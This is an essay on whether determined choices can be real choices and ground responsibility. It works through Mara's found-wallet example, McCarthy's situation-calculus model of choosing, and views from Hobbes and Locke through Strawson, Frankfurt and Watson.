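# Can a Determined Choice Be a Real Choice? Compatibilism, Deliberation and Responsibility

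## What is in dispute: choice, determinism and responsibility

The problem of free will and determinism, among the oldest in philosophy, is whether people can choose freely, and be responsible for what they choose, if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Suppose Mara finds a wallet with 300 euros in it. She imagines keeping it, which would leave her better off and a stranger worse off, and handing it in, which would leave her as she was and the stranger relieved. She likes the first prospect better, and she keeps the wallet. Suppose also that the state of the world long before her birth, together with the laws of nature, guaranteed that she would. Did she choose to keep the wallet, and is she to blame for keeping it?

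### What determinism is, and what it is not

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this means that a full description of the world at one moment, plus the laws, would logically entail a full description of every later moment. The description has to cover the whole world because a distant influence left out of it could change what happens later.

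That breadth makes the thesis troubling. A few minutes before Mara's decision, the causes include her noticing the wallet and wanting the money, which look more like her reasons than like a threat to her freedom. But if determinism is true, her keeping the wallet also follows from the state of the world in 1900, before she was born, together with the laws of nature.

Nobody knows whether determinism is true. The standard interpretation of quantum mechanics counts against it, but deterministic interpretations remain viable, and philosophers disagree about whether we can know. The dispute about choice doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what would follow *if* determinism were true. A narrow failure of determinism would also bring little relief. The encyclopedia entry describes a world that is deterministic except that a few particles appear from nowhere once in a thousand years.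 Determinism is strictly false there, but anyone who worried about Mara would worry just as much.

People often associate determinism with fatalism, the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. Cicero's dialogue *de Fato* (44 BC) records the idle argument, which shows where fatalism leads. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor; if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you see one; so there is no point in seeing a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who himself believed that everything happens by fate, replied that your seeing the doctor is as much fated as your recovery. Similarly, Laius could not have been fated to father Oedipus whether or not he slept with his wife.

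Chrysippus's reply also applies to Mara. If determinism is true, her weighing of the two prospects is one of the events through which the past leads to her keeping the wallet. Her preference still makes a difference, because if she had decided the other way, then, other things being equal, the stranger would have got the money back. The eighteenth-century determinist Baron d'Holbach compared a human being to a swimmer in a current, who thinks himself free because he sometimes consents to go where the stream is taking him anyway. The comparison is misleading because the swimmer ends up downstream whatever he prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) reports wide agreement on both sides of the debate that it misleads.

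This refutes fatalism but not determinism. Carneades, an ancient opponent of the Stoics, recognized this. According to Cicero, he rejected the idle argument and instead argued against Chrysippus that if a web of prior causes binds everything together, then nothing is in our power; but some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Carneades could accept that deliberation is useful and still object that it has causes that were never up to the person deliberating.

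Determinism also differs from compulsion. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in *Freedom and Necessity* (1954) that constraint takes away freedom, but causation as such does not. In his example, a person threatened with a pistol can still choose to disobey. If he gives in, he has been compelled, and no one would hold him responsible if no reasonable person would have refused. Ayer's kleptomaniac is constrained differently. Either he never decides whether to steal, or his decision has no effect because he would steal whatever he decided. An ordinary thief's decision controls whether he steals.

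Mara is like Ayer's ordinary thief. Nobody threatened her, and if she had resolved to hand the wallet in, she would have done so. Ayer concludes that such a person acts freely even if her decision has causes. He considers the objection that causes bind us even when we can't see them, and replies that causing an action is different from forcing it. To say that childhood events caused someone's conduct is to say that people with such a childhood regularly act that way, and a regularity doesn't force anyone. That seems enough to show that being determined and being compelled are different. It doesn't show that only compulsion excuses, and Ayer's opponents focus on this gap.

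Predictability is the last of the ideas easily confused with determinism, but neither implies the other. People have commonly linked the two since 1820, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows every force and every position in nature, and for which nothing in the future would be uncertain. But even in a deterministic world, chaotic systems (those in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones) can defeat any finite predictor, and mathematicians have shown that no intelligence inside a world like ours could compute that world's actual future. Conversely, a friend who knows Mara well might confidently and correctly predict that she will keep the money, even in a world whose laws are not deterministic.

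### Why determinism still looks like a threat

What remains are two worries, one about Mara's options and one about where her action came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) reduces each to a short argument. Applied to Mara, the argument about options is this:

1. Mara kept the wallet of her own free will only if she could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody can do anything except what she in fact does.
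3. So if determinism is true, Mara did not keep the wallet of her own free will.

The first line relies on a picture of the future as a garden of forking paths, in which an agent has one past and several possible futures. The second line rests on the definition of determinism. Given the past and the laws of nature, only one future is possible, and in that future Mara does not hand in the wallet. Incompatibilists think this is enough to show that she was *unable* to hand it in. Their main support for this step is the Consequence Argument, which starts from the thought that nobody has any power over the remote past or the laws of nature.

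The argument about origins leaves options aside:

1. Mara kept the wallet of her own free will only if she was the ultimate source of what she did.
2. If determinism is true, nobody is the ultimate source of anything she does.
3. So if determinism is true, Mara did not keep the wallet of her own free will.

In an ordinary sense, Mara is plainly the source of her action, because she pocketed the wallet because she wanted to, whereas her heartbeat merely happens in her. For her to be the ultimate source, something necessary for the action must originate in her, and nothing independent of her may have been sufficient for it. If determinism is true, conditions in place before Mara existed were sufficient for every part of what she did, including her wanting to do it. Incompatibilists often support this objection with manipulation cases, in which scientists secretly design someone's motives.

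The two arguments are separate, because Mara might have several open futures and still not be the ultimate source of the one she takes. A defender of free will therefore has to answer both. In reply to the argument about open futures, some deny that acting freely requires the ability to do otherwise, and others hold that determined people often have that ability. The usual reply to the argument about origins is to deny that freedom requires being an ultimate source, and hardly anyone maintains that a determined agent could be one.

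### The positions and their names

*Compatibilists* hold that free will, or moral responsibility, can exist even if determinism is true, though they need not believe that it is true. *Incompatibilists* hold that determinism rules them out, but disagree about what to conclude. *Libertarians*, in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine, are incompatibilists who think that people do act freely, and therefore that some choices are not determined.

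*Free will sceptics* think that people lack the kind of free will needed to deserve blame. Older sceptics were mostly hard determinists, who argued that freedom is an illusion because determinism is true. Few philosophers now hold this view, largely because of quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a successor, hard incompatibilism, which holds that people lack this free will whether or not their choices are determined, because the kind of indeterminism that physics might allow would give them no more control.

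Compatibilism is the majority view among professional philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, reported on PhilPeople's *Free will* page, 59 per cent of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, against 19 per cent for libertarianism and 11 per cent for no free will. But many writers now use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility, while others keep it for a claim about free will, and the survey did not define the term. A respondent who thinks that a determined Mara is to blame but could not have done otherwise might well have given the same answer as one who thinks she could.

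### Deserving blame and having to answer

"Responsible" also has several senses. A hurricane can be responsible for ruining a city, and a baby for staining a shirt by being sick on it. Both caused the damage, but no one blames them. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, distinguish this causal sense from several moral ones, and the difference between two of the moral senses matters throughout the debate.

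The first is *basic desert*. Someone who is responsible in this sense deserves blame simply because she did wrong and understood that it was wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good. The sceptics Gregg Caruso and Derk Pereboom deny that anyone is ever responsible in this way. In a thought experiment from the sceptical literature, an all-knowing judge deals with people after their deaths, when punishment can no longer deter or reform anybody. If it could still be right for the judge to treat Mara a little worse because of the wallet, the reason could only be that she deserves it.

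Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas, keep the language of desert but justify the practice of talking and acting this way by its good effects. On their accounts, people may sincerely say that Mara deserves blame, but her desert would not be basic, and the judge after death would have no grounds to punish her.

The other sense is *answerability*. Mara is answerable for keeping the wallet if the act is connected to her capacity to judge what is worth doing, so that others can properly ask her, "Why did you decide to do that?" If her answer is poor, they can press her to reconsider what the act reveals of her, to apologise, or to change. Pereboom grounds this in three forward-looking aims: protecting people from further wrongs, repairing relations between wrongdoer and victim, and improving the wrongdoer's character. Answerability requires responsiveness to reasons,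 the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when they are different, and Pereboom holds that people can have this capacity without free will. *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* (2022) challenges the other half of his view, that without free will there is no basic desert.

So "Is Mara to blame?" is ambiguous. A sceptic can agree with a compatibilist that she should explain herself, return the money and take the criticism to heart. They may disagree only about whether she still deserves blame or punishment after doing all that. Caruso and Pereboom think this is the real disagreement between sceptics and compatibilists.

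### Two questions about one process

Mara represented two options, predicted what each would lead to, compared the results, and acted on the comparison by keeping the wallet. These four steps are the *choice process*. The description doesn't specify whether the process had prior causes. The computer scientist McCarthy (2002) centres his theory on this process in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. In his theory, a person has alternatives and picks, through a deterministic mechanism, the action whose consequences she apparently prefers.

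Whether the choice process is enough for choice is a separate question from whether it is enough for responsibility. Ayer's example of a man with a pistol at his head shows this without relying on determinism. The victim sees that he can refuse, foresees being shot, compares the two outcomes, and hands over the money. He has gone through the whole process and, according to Ayer, has kept the power of choice, but he isn't to blame for handing over the money.

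The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism points out that an incompatibilist can accept that determined people make choices in the sense that a dog or a small child does, and that these choices have effects, while still denying that this amounts to free will. A dog that hesitates between two bowls and settles on one has made a choice, but nobody thinks it could deserve blame for it. The incompatibilist holds that, if determinism is true, Mara is like the dog in this respect.

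Some incompatibilists deny even that a determined choice can be a real choice, because they distinguish *making* a choice from *having* one. On their view, Mara made a choice, since she deliberated and settled the matter, but she had a choice only if she was able to hand the wallet in, and if determinism is true she wasn't. They can accept every fact about what went on in Mara's head and still say that the process falls short of genuine choice. It is not obvious whether this disagreement is about Mara or about the word "choice", and the answer will matter later.

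Some philosophers, known as semi-compatibilists, defend the opposite combination. They think Mara could be morally responsible even if determinism left her no alternative to what she did, because responsibility depends on how her action actually came about. On their view, learning that she never had a choice in the incompatibilist's sense would not settle whether she is to blame.

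## The view that choosing is comparing the predicted consequences of options

Mara compared the predicted consequences of two options and acted on the result. Some philosophers and computer scientists think choosing is nothing more than this, so her choice was real whatever caused her to make the comparison. Their view is more definite than most in this debate because anyone can list the steps and ask which of them determinism would remove. John McCarthy wrote the steps down, but the idea is much older than computers.

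### Hobbes, Locke and Hume

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued about free will with the Anglican bishop John Bramhall. Hobbes held that to consider an action is to imagine its good and bad consequences, and that while a person does this, desire for the action alternates with aversion to it. He called this alternation deliberation, and he called the last desire, which leads directly to the action, the will. The Hobbes scholar Martinich explains that on this account every act of will has an earlier cause. Hobbes saw no threat to liberty in that, because he took liberty to be the absence of outside obstacles to acting. He told Bramhall that denying that a man chooses, because he chooses of necessity, is like denying that fire burns because it burns of necessity. Hobbes thought animals could choose too. On his account, a horse that shies at a strange shape, then comes on again to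 avoid the spur, is deliberating.

This leaves open whether the last desire wins for any good reason or just happens to be the strongest at the time. Locke says more about this in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He takes liberty to be the power to act or refrain as one's mind prefers. In his example, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person the man longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes and is glad to stay, but he isn't at liberty, because he couldn't leave if he preferred to. For the second edition, Locke added that people can suspend a desire, putting off its satisfaction while they examine where it would lead. Mara does this if she is tempted by the money but stops to think before pocketing it. Leisinger argues in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay* that Locke made this power a condition of liberty.

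Locke's correspondent Philippus van Limborch thought that the addition exempted the act of suspending desire from prior causes, and Walsh, in *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*, reports that commentators still disagree about it. If Limborch was right, Locke is a poor predecessor for a determinist theory of choice. But a pause to look at the options doesn't seem to have to be uncaused, since the thought of a fine can cause Mara to hesitate.

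David Hume's account of liberty requires less than McCarthy's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will*, his "hypothetical liberty" is the power to act or not act as one's will decides. Imprisonment can take this power away, but the mere fact that an action has causes doesn't. Nearly everyone outside a prison has liberty in this sense. Unlike McCarthy's theory, Hume's definition doesn't describe how the will reaches a decision.

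### McCarthy's formulas

McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, counted Locke and Hume as allies. He thought that robots capable of more than simple reactions would have to identify their options and reason about them, and he wanted to describe precisely what that involves. To do this he used the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions.

Its central expression, Result(e, s), stands for the situation that would follow if event e occurred in situation s. Let S0 be the moment when Mara has the open wallet in her hand. Then:

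```
Result(Keep, S0) = S1
Result(Return, S0) = S2
```

Neither line states that Mara does anything. Both are true at once, just as a left turn at a junction can lead to the harbour and a right turn to the station. A theory that contains only Result therefore branches, with several possible futures from each situation.

To describe what actually happens, McCarthy adds the expression Occurs(e, s), which asserts that event e does occur in situation s. An axiom connects it with Result:

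```
Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)
```

The next situation is the result of whatever event occurs. If a theory specifies what occurs in every situation, no branches remain, and the theory describes a deterministic world. McCarthy then has to specify what occurs when someone faces a choice between two actions, a1 and a2. Slightly tidied, his formulas are:

```
Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

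Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2
```

Choose compares the two results and yields a1 if the actor prefers the result of a1, and a2 otherwise. Under the Occurs formula, the actor does whatever Choose yields.

Given what Mara prefers and what she expects, the formulas allow exactly one action, but they can't yield it without the results of both options. S2, the situation in which she has handed the wallet in, never comes about. Yet a complete, deterministic explanation of why she kept the wallet has to mention S2, because she compared S1 with it. McCarthy can therefore explain where her alternatives are. They belong to the theory she uses to work out what to do, which branches even if the world doesn't. The strongest point in his favour is that this branching is not a mistake on her part, since a mechanism without it could not make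 the choice.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers more wealth to less and can end up with either one million dollars or two million, so he takes the two million. Mara's choice also involves risk. Suppose she thinks that keeping the 300 euros carries a 10 per cent risk of a 2,000-euro fine. The fine costs her 200 euros on average, so keeping the wallet is worth 100 to her. Returning it brings her no money, but the thought of the stranger's relief is worth 40. She keeps it. If she would also feel guilty about keeping it, and the guilt would be as bad for her as losing 80 euros, keeping it is worth only 20, so she returns it.

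| | Without guilt | With guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 300 − (10% × 2,000) = 100 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| Return | 40 | 40 |
| What Mara does | keeps it | returns it |

The rule is the same in both columns, and Mara acts differently because she predicts a different consequence. A guilt cost of 60 would have been enough to change her action, since Choose yields the second action whenever the actor doesn't prefer the result of the first. A 13 per cent risk of the fine would also have been enough, without any guilt. On this view, her action depends on her reasons in the sense that the same rule can yield a different action when she predicts different consequences.

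Her figures may be wrong. McCarthy assumes only that she compares rough sketches of the future, not complete states of the world. He adds that longer lists of options or probabilistic results wouldn't change the nature of the theory.

A more serious objection is that honest people don't make this calculation. They hand the wallet in because it isn't theirs. McCarthy offers a generalised version in which the actor directly prefers one *action* to another, but he doubts that it is needed, because he can't see how to represent such preferences except as preferences between the resulting situations. Counting guilt among the consequences is one way to represent a scruple about an action as a preference between results. But it doesn't fully capture a person of principle, who would return the wallet even if she could take a pill to prevent guilt. The generalised version does cover her, but it compares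 actions, and predicted consequences may play no part in the comparison.

### Why a lookup table does not choose

Whether something chooses, in McCarthy's sense, depends on how it works inside. In his example, the usual tic-tac-toe program lists the available moves, works out what each would lead to, and plays the best one. (*7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6* (2012), a programmer's blog post, turns his theory into a tic-tac-toe program.) The game has so few positions that a programmer could instead store the right move for each in a table for the program to look up. The two programs could play identically, but McCarthy holds that only the one that compares moves has free will. The other follows situation-action rules, which go straight from a situation to a response.

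The best reason to think the difference between the two programs matters, even if they never behave differently, is that their moves have different explanations. When the usual program avoids a corner, one cause is its prediction that the corner would lose the game. The table program makes no prediction, and whoever filled in the table did the predicting. If Mara acted from a table with a row for every fine and every degree of guilt, nobody could tell by watching her, but the thought of the fine would never be what held her back.

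McCarthy points out that practice often replaces comparison with automatic reaction. The criterion therefore has the odd consequence that a woman who has handed in twenty wallets, and no longer thinks about it, doesn't choose to hand in the twenty-first. Hobbes, by contrast, thought that walking and eating stay voluntary because we once had to deliberate about them, and that a man who kills in sudden anger deserves his punishment because he had his whole life until then to consider whether to do such things. Most people would probably side with Hobbes about credit and blame.

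McCarthy writes that praising or blaming an agent requires more structure than his theory provides, such as a notion of good and bad actions or outcomes, and that for human beings it also requires attention to human peculiarities. Greedy John, for example, has preferences about money but no idea of wrongdoing. Under the old McNaghten test, a defendant is insane if he was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts, and McCarthy observes that this is essentially his own test for the absence of free will. But he also describes a man with schizophrenia who kills someone he imagines to be a CIA agent. Such a man may well have compared the consequences as he saw them, and a court would still find him not guilty by reason of insanity.

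### Choice machines and the reply to fatalism

McCarthy noticed that another computer scientist, Gary Drescher, had a notion of a "choice system" very close to his own. Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* illustrates it with a simulated world. A program specifies how this world begins and how to calculate everything that happens next, so nothing in it could turn out differently. An agent in this world has some fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out what would happen if it moved right or left, and it moves right because it values the fruit and not the fall. Drescher calls such agents choice machines and thinks people are choice machines too.

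He answers the objection that the agent isn't really choosing, because the outcome was settled in advance, by comparing choosing to adding up a list of numbers. The total is settled in advance, but the adding still takes place. Like Hobbes's fire, the example shows that a process can be real although its result is fixed. An incompatibilist can accept that and still object, since many people think that choosing, unlike adding, requires that the result could have been different. The comparison counts against incompatibilists only if choosing is a kind of computation, which is the point in dispute.

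Drescher does better against the fatalist, and his reply goes further than Chrysippus's because it compares how different agents fare. An agent who correctly anticipates consequences and acts on them will achieve more of its goals than one who acts at random or gives up. A fatalist in Mara's place leaves the wallet on the pavement and gets neither the 100 nor the 40. Anyone designing agents to achieve their goals would therefore build in the choice process, and natural selection would tend to favour it. As Drescher puts it, "Inalterability does not imply futility." The agent will never go over the cliff, but it still needs to think about the cliff, because doing so keeps it away from the edge.

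In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2024) argues that thinking isn't redundant even when its outcome is determined. He describes a laptop that plays chess by examining possible continuations. Its battery is full and nothing is going to break, so its program and the position on the board settle its next move. The laptop still has to examine the alternatives, because otherwise it makes no move and the supposedly settled outcome doesn't come about. Rovelli points out that dependence is transitive. The move depends on the calculation, and the calculation depends on the past, so both the past and the calculation determine the move. He thinks these claims seem to conflict only if we imagine deciding as something that happens outside the course of nature.

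Drescher's argument leads him to a stranger conclusion, that he has a choice about some facts about the past. Say that a state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics guarantee that his right hand is up a billion years later. If, on a whim, he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his hand. He claims to have exactly as much choice about whether it had P as about whether to raise his hand, although raising his hand doesn't change the past or cause anything in it.

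Drescher applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. An almost infallible predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Drescher would take only the closed box, although its contents are already fixed when he chooses.

Drescher would answer the Consequence Argument by denying that our lack of power over the remote past rules out having a *choice* about some facts in it. He admits that he has no precise theory of the "would be if" relation his reasoning depends on, so it's hard to tell whether he has discovered something about choice or given his opponents a reason to reject his account. McCarthy's formulas, at least, don't commit anyone to choices about the past, because they cover only what follows from an action.

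### What "could" means to a planner

Mara will say afterwards that she could have handed the wallet in. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the process of choosing explains what she means. In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), he challenges readers to describe, without using words like "can", "possible", "able" or "choose", the state of the world that makes such a claim true. This is hard, because a table with three apples on it looks the same whether or not there *could* have been four.

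He finds his answer in simple planning programs. Such a planner has a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions that lead from one state to another. One strategy is to collect every state that these actions can reach from the start. If there is a way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, then Berkeley goes into the collection too. The planner marks a state as reachable before it selects a plan, and the selected plan may never go there. Its own actions have to count as reachable from the beginning, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through.

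Yudkowsky proposes that "I could" is what this mark feels like to a creature that plans. Mara could hand the wallet in because she knows of an action that would get it back to the stranger. People who hear that the world is deterministic take it to mean that every action except one is impossible, and they understand "impossible" as a planner would, as a reason to rule an option out. That seems to contradict their sense of having options. Yudkowsky thinks the conflict is illusory because the set of options is a feature of the search. He compares it to the fifty-fifty chance a person assigns to a coin that has landed but that they haven't seen. The chance reflects the person's uncertainty, since the coin already shows heads or tails.

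For this reason he thinks "could" is short for "could, if I wanted". He accepts both that a man with no wish to die could jump off a cliff and that it is physically impossible that he will hit the ground. The second claim requires only that it is impossible for the man to choose to jump. A decision procedure also can't save effort by going straight to the action it will produce, because that action depends on the comparison. The procedure has to suppose in turn that it produces each of several actions, and work out what would follow. All but one of these suppositions are false, and the procedure can't determine which one is true until it has finished.

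McCarthy (2000) had already defined "can" in a similar way, using simple deterministic machines. Each machine is in a numbered state and sends signals to the others. To find out what a machine can bring about, we disconnect its outputs and ask what would happen if other signals replaced them. In his example, three machines start in state 0. The first is about to send the signal 2, which will move the second machine to state 2, and the second machine's state number never goes down. If the first had sent 1 instead, the second would have moved to state 1. So the first machine can put the second in state 1, but it won't. The third machine can't, because whatever signal it sends, the first machine's signal moves the second past state 1.

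What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would make him do it. If we cut where decisions reach the rest of the brain, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks several of these notions are useful and none is the single correct one. We could narrow the notion until a person can do only what he actually does, but McCarthy calls that version superfluous. Incompatibilists reply that it is the one that matters for blame. They also object to "could if she wanted", especially where someone is unable to want the alternative.

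### Dennett on what an agent can avoid

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Daniel Dennett tried to separate determinism from inevitability, defining his terms so that some events in a deterministic world are "evitable", meaning that agents can avoid them. As McCarthy summarises the book, evolution has made more and more events evitable, especially those that are bad for the organism.

McCarthy agreed with Dennett that free will evolved, but he thought evitability was the wrong thing to look for. If a species with eyes but no blink reflex evolves the reflex, corneal injuries become evitable in Dennett's sense, though no animal has compared any options. An animal that weighs the danger to its eyes before going through some bushes exercises free will in McCarthy's sense and also makes an injury evitable in Dennett's. Dennett told him by email that the blink reflex involves no significant free will,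 so they disagreed less about the cases than about which concept describes them.

McCarthy also objects that avoiding something assumes a normal course of events from which the agent departs, while a choice between two actions is symmetric. Mara's case supports this. We can describe her as able to avert the stranger's loss or as having an opportunity to gain 300 euros, depending on what we treat as normal, but her comparison is the same either way.

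Dennett also claimed more for free will than McCarthy did. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), he defends a kind of free will that he considers consistent with neuroscience and enough to justify praise, blame, reward and punishment.

### Is the dispute about a word?

Manuel and Lenore Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, describe nearly the same process as McCarthy but deny that it is free will. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, and conclude that no animal or machine has it. They define the *exercise* of free will as choosing, from two or more options, the one that the chooser believes has the greatest utility. Animals and machines with the right kind of brain can do that.

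Their model of such a brain is the Conscious Turing Machine, in which many specialised processors compete to put a piece of information on a small stage, from which it goes out to all the others. Faced with a chess position, the machine broadcasts to itself that it has several possible moves, then works out what would follow from each. This computation takes time, and until it finishes, the machine knows that it has options but not which one it will take. The Blums think that during this time it "can rightly claim to have free will". That is hard to reconcile with their definition unless "free will" has two meanings. They also agree with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who calls decisions "genuinely free" when they come from unimpeded conscious deliberation.

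McCarthy, Dehaene and the Blums could watch every event in Mara's brain and disagree only about what to call it. Hume suspected that the whole controversy was verbal, and hoped to show that everyone had always accepted both liberty and necessity, in any reasonable sense of the words. We can check this with Yudkowsky's trick of forbidding a word. If we forbid the term "free will", nothing remains of the dispute between McCarthy and the Blums. But sceptics would still reject the claim that Mara deserves to suffer for what she did, even if it helps nobody, and some compatibilists would still accept it, so that dispute isn't verbal.

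The writer and podcaster Sam Harris holds that free will is an illusion. Julius (2026) replied on the online forum LessWrong, in *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, by describing how someone chooses a film. They think of some titles, imagine watching them, compare them and settle on one. Julius proposes that "Did you have free will?" should mean "Did your algorithm run?", and distinguishes two senses of "could have done otherwise". In the ordinary sense, Mara could have done otherwise if she would have acted differently given different reasons or circumstances. In the other sense, she could have done otherwise only if a different action was possible with exactly the same past and laws of nature. Julius uses only the ordinary sense in defending free will, and thinks it is the one people normally use.

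Harris has compared compatibilists to people who announce that Atlantis is real because Sicily exists. Several commenters on the essay made the related but gentler point that Harris accepts every step of the algorithm and rejects only the label. Julius conceded that the essay may have rebutted Harris less than intended, but maintained that the disagreement was about concepts as well as words, because a framework that separates choosing orange juice from having a muscle spasm explains more than one that doesn't. That explanatory advantage is a good reason to have some word for the choice process, but not much of a reason to insist that the word be "free will".

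Julius soon replied to the original essay in *Contra Myself on Free Will* (2026). The reply's most pressing argument concerns a woman who weighs her options and kills her children because she no longer wants them. She is now sterile and will never reoffend, and only one police officer knows what she did, so punishing her would deter nobody. The original essay had rejected retribution and allowed only forward-looking responses to wrongdoing, which seems to imply letting her go. Such responses would also treat a murderer much as we treat a bear that has mauled a hiker, as a danger to manage. Julius finds both results unacceptable and suggests that wrongdoers have a kind of desert because they produced the act through their own evaluation of reasons, but is unsure whether this would bring back the retributive cruelty that the original essay set out to escape.

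## Compatibilists who ask for more than deliberation

Julius tried to ground desert in the wrongdoer's own evaluation of reasons. Most compatibilists think responsibility requires more, because some agents evaluate their options well and still seem to deserve only partial blame, or none.

Compatibilists disagree about what responsibility requires beyond choice in McCarthy's sense. Imagine three other people who might have found the wallet instead of Mara. A four-year-old thinks of the sweets she could buy and how cross her father would be, and hides the wallet behind the sofa. A man addicted to heroin works out the quickest way to turn 300 euros into a dose. A psychopath estimates the risk of a fine more accurately than Mara does and foresees the owner's distress, but sees in it no reason to give the money back. All three choose in McCarthy's sense, because they go through the whole choice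 process.

### Resentment, indignation and guilt

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson started from what people do when they hold each other responsible. We care a great deal about what other people's actions show about their attitude to us. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. The person wronged may feel resentment, a bystander may feel indignation on her behalf, and the wrongdoer may feel guilt. Strawson calls these responses reactive attitudes, and thinks they all express a demand that people show one another some goodwill or regard. On his account, to regard Mara as responsible is to be ready to respond to her in these ways.

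He then looks at when we drop these responses. Some pleas are about the act. If Mara mistook the wallet for her own, the owner has nothing to resent, but we still expect consideration from her, as we would from anyone. Other pleas are about the agent, such as "he's only a child" or "that's purely compulsive behaviour", and these lead us to suspend the demand for consideration. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. We can fight or even negotiate with someone we regard this way, but we can't quarrel with him. Strawson includes anyone who wholly lacks a moral sense, meaning that he isn't susceptible to feelings such as guilt and obligation. So the person we hold responsible has to be capable of ordinary adult relationships, in which people make this demand of each other and of themselves.

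Strawson argues that determinism gives us no reason to exempt everyone from the demand for goodwill, because it doesn't imply that nobody knows what they are doing and can't imply that everyone is abnormal. His best evidence comes from children. A child becomes responsible by degrees, and parents' praise and punishment are at first partly rehearsal. Strawson says it would be grotesque to think that the child's behaviour is gradually ceasing to be determined, so becoming responsible can't be a matter of escaping causation.

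The remark about abnormality is less convincing. The philosopher Paul Russell objected that we excuse people because they are incapacitated, and an incapacity doesn't have to be rare. A poison in the water could incapacitate everybody. If determinism removes some capacity that responsibility requires, it does so for all of us, however normal we are.

Strawson also replies that we couldn't give up the reactive attitudes, whatever theory we accepted, and that if we could, the sensible way to decide whether to do so would be to ask what human life would gain or lose. But being unable to stop resenting people doesn't show that they deserve it, any more than a jealous husband's inability to stop suspecting his wife shows that she is unfaithful. Later compatibilists recognized this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace (1994) starts from norms of fairness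 and asks what someone must be like for it to be *fair* to hold her to moral demands. To answer Russell, a compatibilist also has to say which capacity the child and the addict lack, and then show that a determined adult can have it.

### Caring which desire wins

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for the missing capacity in the structure of a person's desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not have some desire a second-order desire. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it. Wanting to have a desire is therefore different from wanting it to move you to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that does move a person to act her *will*. If she wants a particular desire to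 be her will, she has a *second-order volition*.

Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. He counts all very young children and all animals that have desires as wantons, and perhaps some adults. A wanton can reason about how to get what he wants and compare courses of action, so he goes through the whole process of choosing, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt accepts that some animals make choices, and even that they appear to deliberate, but he thinks they lack free will. Not every compatibilist would agree. The philosopher Christian List requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's actions for free will, and a clever wanton seems able to meet all three conditions.

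Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it and fights it, but always loses. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which of them he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt says that the willing addict's will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But he also takes the drug because he wants this craving to move him, so he takes it of his own free will and may be responsible for it. The unwilling addict can say that the force moving him isn't his own. Scanlon points out that the unwilling addict is unfree in a way he minds and is also not morally responsible, but that these are different matters.

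On this theory, Mara keeps the wallet of her own free will if she wants her desire for the money to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt thinks this can be true even if prior causes determined that she would have the will she wants. But if she despises her greed and gives in to it anyway, her will isn't the one she wants, so it seems she doesn't act of her own free will. Most people would still blame her, perhaps after feeling some sympathy.

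Gary Watson raised a more basic difficulty in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is only another desire, so a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, not caring which of them wins. Adding a third-order desire raises the same problem again. Frankfurt foresaw this regress and thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If it means more, he argued, then the commitment is what matters, and she could commit directly to a course of action. The hierarchy of desires would then be unnecessary. I think no reply that keeps the hierarchy at the centre of the theory has fully met this objection. Frankfurt's later work appealed to *wholeheartedness*, roughly the absence of conflict among a person's higher-order desires, but a person can be free of conflict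 because she has never thought about the matter.

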